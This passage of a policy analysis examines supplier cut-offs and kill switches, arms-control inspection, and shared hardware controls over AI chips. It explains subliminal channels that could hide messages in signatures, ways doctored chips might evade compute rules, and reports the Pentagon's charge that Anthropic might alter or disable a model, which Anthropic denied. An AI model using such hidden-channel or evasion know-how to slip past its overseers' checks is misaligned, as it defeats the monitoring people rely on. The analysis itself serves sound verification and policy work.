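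The speed limit is more likely a deliberate setting than a fault. It is 161 kilometres an hour, a round 100 miles an hour, and Zelensky said that Starshield worked normally at speed when Ukraine tested it elsewhere in Europe. h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026) reports that the defence ministry's tests in November found the limit in occupied territory but not in areas that Kyiv controls. Ukrainian military sources also described trouble near the front, so the boundary is unclear.

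The motive is less certain, but the timing suggests coercion. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections. His negotiators had complained about the attacks at a tense meeting in Miami on 9 October, and American officials had privately threatened to stop sharing warnings of Russian missile launches. If the aim was to protect the refineries, it failed at first, as Cook reports that Ukraine resumed the attacks on 15 October, one day after the drones began to lose their connections.

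Ukraine also had trouble finding anyone who would hear a complaint. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he declined. Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026) reports that his office referred them to the Air Force and Space Force. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) adds that he considered the disruptions a contractual matter. Such a cut-off is no less harmful to people facing drone attacks, but it is a poor bargaining tool, because a government that doesn't know whether a president, a general or a chief executive has cut it off can't know whose demands to meet.

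### Three Microsoft customers

In 2025 three organisations lost services from Microsoft for three different reasons: American sanctions, European sanctions and the company's own rules.

In February Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies risked penalties if they provided services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. That wording leaves it unclear who closed the account. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a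 German open-source product.

The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara said that Microsoft had blocked it from its own data without notice, although it had paid for its licences and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court had ruled. Microsoft said only that it was committed to its customers and was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The pressure in this case came from Europe, although Microsoft is an American company.

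In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered an outside review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. An Israeli official said the decision did no operational harm. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data within days of the first article.

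Human rights groups and protesting Microsoft employees welcomed that cut-off and asked the company to go further. Many of those who objected to Khan's loss of email would probably agree. The two views are consistent if a cut-off is judged by its reason and the process behind it. Microsoft named the rule, investigated for six weeks and disabled only the services involved. But the technical power was the same in all three cases, and a law that abolished foreign companies' ability to cut off customers would protect the intelligence unit as well as the prosecutor.

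### Chinese buses in Norway

Western governments are also dependent customers. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to keep out interfering radio signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other an older bus from VDL, a Dutch one. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, including in the systems that control the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air.

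Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access, and said nobody could steer the bus remotely. Yutong replied that it followed local laws, stored the data in Germany and used it only for maintenance. Danish and British authorities began looking into the Chinese buses in their own countries. A manager at Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said the problem affected every kind of vehicle and device with Chinese electronics.

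Ruter's remedies were fairly simple. It could disconnect a bus from the network by removing its SIM card, and it planned to delay incoming updates so that its engineers could inspect them first. Unlike an F-35, a bus works normally without a connection to its maker, although Yutong could still refuse to sell spare parts.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US military was worried about an American supplier, Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using for purposes that included processing intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wanted to make sure the government didn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept those limits. In March it formally designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* describes a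 second suit, in an appeals court in Washington, in which Anthropic called the Pentagon's actions arbitrary and beyond its authority.

The Pentagon's argument in court resembles one that a European defence ministry might make about the F-35. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during a military operation if the company decided that someone was crossing its "red lines".

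Anthropic answered that it couldn't, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, declared that its staff had no way to log into the military's systems, change the model or shut it down. According to LLMBase, he added that any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company repeated the point in its April appeal and noted that the Pentagon could test each model before using it.

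These answers largely address the fear of a shutdown in the middle of an operation, because a model's maker can't recall a copy held on a classified network. They are less reassuring about the fear that Anthropic might alter a model before delivering it, since tests can't cover every situation in which a large model might behave unexpectedly. Anthropic also remains free to stop supplying new versions, because the approval rule lets the Pentagon block an update it distrusts but doesn't require the company to offer one.

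The passages that these outlets quote from the Pentagon's filings contain no evidence that Anthropic had ever disabled or sabotaged a model in military use. Like the European rumours about the F-35, the charge concerned what a supplier might be able to do. American officials had asked allies to accept their assurances about the jet, but did not accept a similar assurance from Anthropic. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms much more easily than Denmark could give up its jets, because OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the military's classified network.

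### Fast and slow cut-offs

The time a cut-off takes to do harm affects how a holder can use it.

| What the supplier withholds | Example | How soon it hurts | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Starshield in Ukraine | Overnight | Slower drones and stationary terminals |
| Intelligence | Ukraine, March 2025 | Within hours or days | Its own sources and those of other allies |
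| Email and cloud accounts | Nayara Energy | The same day | Its refinery and any data stored elsewhere |
| Mission data | F-35 | As enemy defences change | A jet that flies but is easier to shoot down |
| Spare parts | F-35 | As stocks run out | A shrinking fleet |
| New model versions | Claude on a classified network | As better models appear elsewhere | A working model that falls behind |

Suppose an air force with 30 jets lost its supply of parts, and a tenth of the jets still flying broke down for good each month. It would have 28 left after three weeks, so the cut-off would hardly matter in a short war. After seven months it would have 14. Withholding parts is therefore much stronger leverage in a long dispute than in a sudden crisis. The delay also gives the customer time to negotiate, so the threat can succeed before anyone carries it out.

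A slow cut-off is easier to disguise than a sudden one. Because F-35 parts are often late, a government that wanted to pressure a customer could let the delays grow and blame the factory. Like the Jakarta company whose licence renewals were "under review", the customer would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

Fast cut-offs are more tempting to use because the holder can reverse them just as fast. Washington could restore intelligence to Ukraine in a day, whereas an air force that had stripped half its jets for parts would need months or years to recover. That may be why Ukraine has faced several brief cut-offs since 2022, while Turkey is the only country to have been expelled from the F-35 programme. In the second section's inequality, a fast cut-off has a high q and a low L, and a slow one the reverse. A 20 per cent yearly chance of losing 50 and a 2 per cent chance of losing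 500 both produce an average loss of 10 a year. But a state may need only a spare satellite link to guard against the first, and another air force to guard against the second.

AI chips without a lock would be at the slow end. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 148 times in 54 days, on a cluster of about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost about 6 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. If Nvidia refused to supply a data centre in Jakarta with parts or software updates, the data centre would miss security fixes and might be unable to run the newest models, but most of its chips would still be working a year later. If the chips needed 30-day licences, all of them could stop within a month.

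## Monitoring equipment and the fear of spying

Monitoring equipment can't stop a chip or ground a jet, but governments often resist it for the same reason they resist an off-switch: a foreign power could use it for something other than its official purpose. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned missiles also sees the base's layout and where its guards stand, which would help anyone planning an attack.

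### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed on limits could save some of that money without changing the balance between them. Fear of secret cheating is the common explanation for their failure to agree, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by giving inspectors enough access.

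In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it won't. Inspections must detect cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement). They also must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal (the security requirement).

In slightly simplified notation, inspections meet the transparency requirement if

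δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. A cheater loses the rewards of the deal whether it succeeds or is caught, because new weapons soon become obvious. S is the value the deal saves the two sides, so it is also the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward. G is the cheater's gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the next period's gains.

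Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.2, S is 1, G is 4, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Inspectors then have to detect at least 61 per cent of attempts to cheat. If G is only 2, 11 per cent is enough. The security requirement limits how thorough inspections can be. If the monitored state would be in danger once inspectors could detect 50 per cent of attempts, the two sides could make a deal when G is 2 but not when it is 4. Without that limit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could keep admitting more inspectors until cheating was hopeless.

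Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the cold war.

| Case | Could a rival check from outside? | Would inspections reveal dangerous secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, they took years to build, mostly in the open | No inspections needed | Treaties |
| Armies and aircraft, same period | No, conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly go to war | Yes | No deal |
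| Nuclear arms freeze, 1964 | Not well enough | Yes | No deal |
| SALT I nuclear talks, 1969–72 | Yes, by satellite | No inspections needed | Treaty |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, the launchers moved around | Yes | No deal |
| Medium-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Few, after negotiators redesigned the inspections | Treaty |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | Yes | War |

A state may resist inspections to hide its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

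The two rounds of missile talks are good evidence because the rivals and the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between them, and Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network (2026), argues that changes of leadership can themselves make arms control possible. Officials may also cite spying as a respectable excuse for refusing inspections. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important the cases were but doesn't measure how much of the spending this problem caused.

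### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice, but Iraq hid documents and equipment from them. In 1995 UNSCOM added a remote monitoring system. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) describes it as 30 cameras at seven plants that could have made chemical or biological weapons.

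UNSCOM also began to eavesdrop. A press report on the Global Policy Forum website dates the operation to February 1996 and says the United States supplied equipment because Iraq kept anticipating the inspectors' visits. In *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported that inspectors carried commercial receivers and recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

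The recordings could help inspectors find hidden weapons, because one of Saddam's security services was in charge of concealing them. But the same service protected Saddam, and the United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Even an honest search for weapons would therefore have produced information useful for a coup.

According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians who installed and ran UNSCOM's monitoring equipment hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about the antennas, and the messages were unrelated to its search for banned weapons. CBS News reported that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM overcome Iraq's concealment, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

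UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let it return. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, but the detailed press reports of spying appeared in the weeks after the break, so they can't have caused it. According to the Washington Institute, the Security Council created a replacement, UNMOVIC, a year after UNSCOM left. Its inspectors didn't get into Iraq until November 2002, and the United States invaded four months later.

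Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam's palaces and security services, and that senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Suspicion was also reasonable, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. But American spying gave Iraq a reason to obstruct the inspections that could have shown it had no hidden weapons.

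### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, of similar spying, though with much weaker evidence. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

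In official letters that June, published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of inaction and complicity but not of spying. Iranian politicians went further. One member of parliament claimed that guards had found microchips in inspectors' shoes, according to Iran International. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported that an adviser to the speaker of parliament had accused Grossi of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Neither accuser seems to have published proof. By September 2026, however, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) was officially blaming past breaches of confidentiality for sabotage at inspected sites.

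According to The Jerusalem Post (2025), Grossi called the claims about Israel "lies" and said that the bombed sites were already well known. The agency has admitted one lapse. After inspecting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow in May 2025, two inspectors took pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this an oversight. It says that the agency returned the pages within two weeks and that they contained nothing that compromised security. Iran barred the two inspectors anyway. The agency also said in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected the agency's confidential documents.

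Inspections partly recovered in the autumn of 2025. According to the IAEA, Grossi told its board in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. But *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Iran cancelled an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites when the board passed a resolution demanding more information. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

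As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency into the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency can't account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which its head, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about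 its programme.

Iran has an obvious motive for hiding the uranium whether or not it believes its own accusations. But it would have reason to worry even if the inspectors were honest. The agency sends its findings to member states, including the United States, so a report identifying the tunnel that held the uranium could be used to choose targets without anybody leaking it. When reporters asked Grossi whether he would tell the board exactly where the uranium was, he said he was bound by the agency's directives but left room to negotiate over Iran's secrecy concerns.

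Coe and Vaynman suggested that a neutral monitor could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state was keeping its promises, provided both sides trusted the monitor to be impartial and to keep spies out. UNSCOM failed to keep spies out, and the IAEA's duty to report makes it hard for the agency to keep a secret from a state that may attack.

### Monitoring that states accepted

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how a narrower measurement can ease fears of spying. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They settled for continuous monitoring of one factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations,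 but both sides thought the arrangement good enough.

States accepted monitoring on a much larger scale under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world, most of which are now working. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

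The stations that monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reveal little besides explosions and earthquakes. A seismometer can detect a test thousands of kilometres away, so it doesn't have to stand near a weapons laboratory. The host country usually runs the station, and every member state can get the data, so no government has exclusive access. The treaty also provides for a more intrusive measure, sending inspectors to a suspicious site, but this isn't available until the treaty enters into force. Several states whose ratification is required, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

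### How both sides can trust one sensor

The host of a monitoring sensor could forge its data, and the supplier could design it to send more information than agreed. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for decades. If the United States put a seismometer in a Soviet borehole, the Americans would fear that the Soviets, who control the cable, might replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. The Soviets would fear that the device might send hidden messages about something other than seismic activity.

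The solution developed roughly as follows:

1. The sensor could encrypt everything with a secret key. The Soviets then couldn't forge a reading, but they couldn't read what was leaving their territory either.
2. The sensor could instead send its readings openly, followed by a short code calculated from the readings and a secret key. The Soviets could read the data, and any change to it would make the code wrong. But they couldn't check the code itself, which might contain a message. The Americans could hand over each key after a month so that the Soviets could check old codes, though by then any secret would be gone.
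3. The sensor could sign each reading with a private key, as the issuer of a chip licence does, and everyone could have the public key. The Soviets could check each message before letting it out but still couldn't forge one. If the Americans didn't know the private key either, they couldn't invent an explosion, and a neutral country could trust the record.

Simmons found a flaw in the third approach. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same reading can have a huge number of valid signatures. A rigged sensor can send a message by selecting among them. It might try random numbers until the signature ends in 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", which takes two attempts on average. Anyone checking the signature would still find it valid. Simmons called this a "subliminal channel".

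Monitoring equipment can reveal dangerous information through just a few hidden digits. In 1978 the US government was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten digits hidden in a signature could identify one silo. If the Soviet Union had known which silos were full, it could have aimed its missiles only at those.

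One remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each reading. Another is to let the host help choose the random number, so that the sensor can't use it to send a message.

Signatures can't reveal a second antenna, which was the problem in Iraq, so the host has to examine the hardware. If the monitoring side delivers ten identical sensors, the host can pick five at random to take apart and install the others. It would have a 50 per cent chance of finding a single doctored sensor, and a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one if three were doctored. The monitoring side also has to protect the sensor's surroundings, because a signature can be genuine even when the sensor is recording the wrong piece of ground. Burying the sensor deep and making it erase its key if opened give partial protection.

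### What a report on AI chips could reveal

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that arms control is hardest when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and both the armed forces and the wider economy use it heavily. AI meets both conditions. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Anyone who looks inside to find out may also see military work and commercial secrets.

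| What the report contains | What a rival could learn | A less revealing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location | Where to send spies or missiles | The country, or a maximum distance from a known server |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The size of the models in training | Whether use passed an agreed limit |
| Customers' names | Which ministries and companies depend on the site | Confirmation that no customer is on a banned list |
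| Program code and traffic between chips | Training methods | A pass or fail from a sealed computer |

Even routine usage figures can reveal sensitive information. Suppose a report shows that 10,000 H100 chips ran together for 30 days, each at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second. From the total, about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a competitor could work out roughly how large a model the owner could have trained. A list of customers would be worse for a dependent state if the government that received it also held an off-switch. The list would show that government how large the loss from a shutdown would be (L in the second section's inequality) and which hospitals and banks would suffer most.

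Simmons's problem also applies to AI chips. The H100 signs its attestation reports with ECDSA, a common method that uses a fresh random number each time. In principle, its firmware could choose numbers that carried hidden messages, although nobody has shown that it does. If 10,000 chips each hid ten binary digits in one report a day, together they could send 12,500 bytes a day, or about 2,000 words, which is enough for a list of customers. At that rate, sending a large AI model of a trillion bytes would take more than 200,000 years.

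Recent proposals are designed to limit the information that leaves the data centre. A location check, for example, needs only the time a signal takes to travel. Nvidia's customers can read the code of its monitoring software, but they can't control whom Nvidia later shares the data with.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the harder task of checking what the chips compute. It combines security features inside the chips with separate monitoring devices attached to them, and adds checks that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. The separate devices would help a state that distrusts American chips, because its own engineers could help build and inspect the devices. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or still needs rigorous testing, according to the paper.

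To limit disclosure, the owner can keep the full records and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the record, but the owner can't change the record later without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors then choose some records at random, and a sealed computer repeats the recorded work and reports only whether that work broke the rules.

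The number of records inspectors need to check depends on the size of the violation. If forbidden training accounts for 100 of 1,000 records, checking 30 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it accounts for only 10, inspectors have to check about 300 for similar confidence. A treaty that also banned small experiments would therefore expose far more records than one that limited only very large training projects, which could leave most unopened. This is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, and it is harder to manage here because better algorithms keep making smaller projects more dangerous.

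The sealed computer would briefly hold some of the owner's most valuable secrets, so both sides would need to inspect its hardware and agree on its software. It would also need to stay disconnected except to send its one-word answer. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the design that seals a second processor in beside the AI chip, would check compliance where the chip does its work, so the records would not have to be moved.

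## Switches that need several countries to agree

As long as the United States alone can stop the chips in Jakarta, Indonesia has to trust the United States. One alternative is to divide control of the switch among several governments so that none can use it alone. The United States and its NATO allies have shared control of some nuclear weapons since the late 1950s, and their experience gives some idea of how this works in practice.

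### Two keys for one missile

In 1958 Britain agreed to host 60 American Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), firing a missile took two keys. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear attack with the missile.

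Britain wanted this veto partly because the Labour opposition was attacking the government over American nuclear operations on British soil. Ministers asked for terms that would "at least appear" to give them some physical control.

The American key was easier to bypass than the British one. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and another recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". Engineers corrected the fault, but Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps still have armed a missile without American permission. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. The owner of a data centre would have a similar advantage over a foreign key-holder.

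### Coded locks

General Maxwell Taylor advised in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that American law barred the president from transferring nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or the approval of Congress. But members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found that some allied forces already had effective possession of the weapons. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), the transcript of a secret hearing, the chairman calls American custody "token" and worries about spies, unstable governments and a "Colonel's Revolt".

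The remedy was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those for American troops. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected the locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter soldiers from firing without orders. The locks couldn't fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized unless it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and some designers of AI chips have reached the same conclusion about chips.

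General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, told the committee that the locks could in effect disarm his own side. If an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, the codes might never arrive. Wiesner had suggested that the government could release the codes to the American custodian at each site if necessary. That would keep the weapons usable, but it would weaken the locks in a crisis, when unauthorised use was most likely.

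### Why some states accepted and others refused

NATO allies accepted American nuclear weapons under American control mainly because they feared the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, Italy and West Germany did not ask in the 1950s when or how the United States might use the weapons on their soil. Italy later wanted "control in the use" of them, and the Scandinavian members stayed out. Turkey saw its American missiles as a sign of commitment, and the National Security Archive quotes the Turkish defence minister's warning that removing them would hurt "confidence" in the United States. Bell (2022) interviewed American and NATO leaders and found that allies still join the nuclear mission voluntarily, although Germany's size and position make it a special case.

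Pakistan faced a different choice, because the weapons were its own. In 2001 the United States offered to help secure them. Khan's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* reports that Pakistan accepted training but declined equipment it considered intrusive. To fit permissive action links, it would have had to reveal details of its warheads. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, quotes a New York Times report that the Pakistanis also suspected that American locks contained a secret "kill switch". American law also restricted the transfer of the locks. The United States still spent almost $100 million over six years on other help, according to the same report, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review (2007).

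Indonesia would own its AI chips, as Pakistan owned its warheads, but it couldn't make equivalent chips itself, so it might accept a foreign lock, as NATO allies did. It would probably be more willing to accept one if it held one of the keys.

### How many signatures to require

Under threshold approval, a command takes effect only when at least k of n separate key-holders sign it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that a chip could use to check firmware updates in this way. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the update, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, and accepts the update once it has counted valid signatures from k different signers. The signers would answer to different governments, unlike the two agencies that each held part of the Clipper chip's keys, which both answered to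 the same president.

Suppose that five governments hold keys and decide independently. Each approves a justified shutdown with probability 0.8 and an abusive one with probability 0.1. If one signature is enough, a justified shutdown fails only when all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.03 per cent. But an abusive one passes 41 per cent of the time, because any one of the five can order it. If the rule requires three signatures, the chance of passing a justified shutdown is

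10 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.942

The terms cover exactly three, four and five approvals. The same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.9 per cent for an abusive shutdown.

But allies often vote together, so the last two columns of the table assume that three of the five governments act as a bloc and make a single decision, with the same probabilities as before.

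| Signatures needed | Justified, all independent | Abusive, all independent | Justified, with a bloc of three | Abusive, with a bloc of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 99.2% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 92.8% | 10.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 80% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 77% | 1.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 51% | 0.1% |

Under the three-of-five rule, the bloc decides every vote and the other two governments' keys make no difference. An abusive shutdown becomes almost 12 times as likely to pass. The danger may be greater still, because an abusive proposal would usually come from a government. If the bloc's leader proposed the shutdown and its allies followed, it would pass every time under a three-of-five rule and 19 per cent of the time under a four-of-five rule. Indonesia should therefore ask how many independent groups the key-holders form, as well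 as how many keys there are.

When a decision needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds n − k + 1 votes, which is three of the five under a three-of-five rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto, because a coalition could otherwise write rules against them.

### A processor that enforces agreed rules

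The two reports by Petrie and Aarne belong to a three-part series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, the most detailed plan for shared control of AI chips. Governments would agree on the rules, and a "guarantee processor" sealed in with each chip would enforce them without revealing the owner's work.

One such rule might forbid any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor would keep a log of the operations that went into its chip's results, and attach the log to any data it sent to another chip. The log has to list each chip's operations separately so that none are counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if the log held only a running total, the first chip's 2,000 would be added again when the data returned, giving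 5,000.

A developer could also try to disguise one large run as several small ones by loading a half-trained model as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chips should accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor has inspected it or perhaps three months have passed. With that delay, ten successive runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than two years.

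AI changes quickly, so the rules would have to change too. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of major states must all sign each new set of rules, and smaller states could share one signature. Each set expires after a period such as three months, and a chip without a current set stops working. The expiry keeps everyone on the current rules, but it would also let one state threaten to shut down all the chips by refusing to sign.

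To prevent this, a majority could extend the old rules. If one state could do so alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. But if an extension took two of three approvers, any two could refuse it and demand concessions from the third. The devices that hold the signing keys could perhaps number their signatures so that no state could approve two conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

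### How rivals could check the chips

A government would also need to know that the chips match the agreed design. Publishing the design helps, but an open design can still have a hidden weakness. Some experts suspect, for example, that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest having engineers from rival states develop the sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another.

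After manufacture, inspectors would choose some chips at random, scan them in detail and compare them with the design. If they tested one chip in 1,000, their chance of finding at least one doctored chip would be 95 per cent if there were 3,000 of them, 63 per cent if there were 1,000, and less than 10 per cent if there were 100. Random inspection would therefore make it risky to equip a large secret training cluster with doctored chips, but it would offer little protection against the theft of a model, for which one compromised chip may be enough. Assigning the finished chips to customers at random would at least prevent a saboteur from reliably buying the doctored ones.

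Rivals that couldn't agree on one guarantee processor might each supply their own. A chip could contain an American and a Chinese processor, and lock whenever their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then not be enough to evade the rules. But either side could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong outputs, so each would have a unilateral off-switch. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version with three processors that goes by the majority output, which would avoid the problem if the third came from a manufacturer that neither side controlled.

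### Fixed rules or orders from officials

A fixed rule is harder to use for pressure than a discretionary command that lets officials stop a particular customer, because the rule treats every chip alike. Washington couldn't punish Indonesia over a tariff, for example, without changing the rules for everyone. But a general rule can still target one country. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a majority that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country.

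Fixed rules also miss some dangers. A chip cannot detect whether someone searching for software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. No fixed rule can determine how to handle a shipment that a government claims to have lost but may have sent to a secret data centre. Officials would want to refuse licences for those chips, which would mean using discretion again.

Under the original, more ambitious flexHEG idea, chips would check compliance with the rules entirely by themselves, without revealing their location, and permanent limits would stop governments from adding a kill switch later. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise one, and get the program right the first time because nobody could change it.

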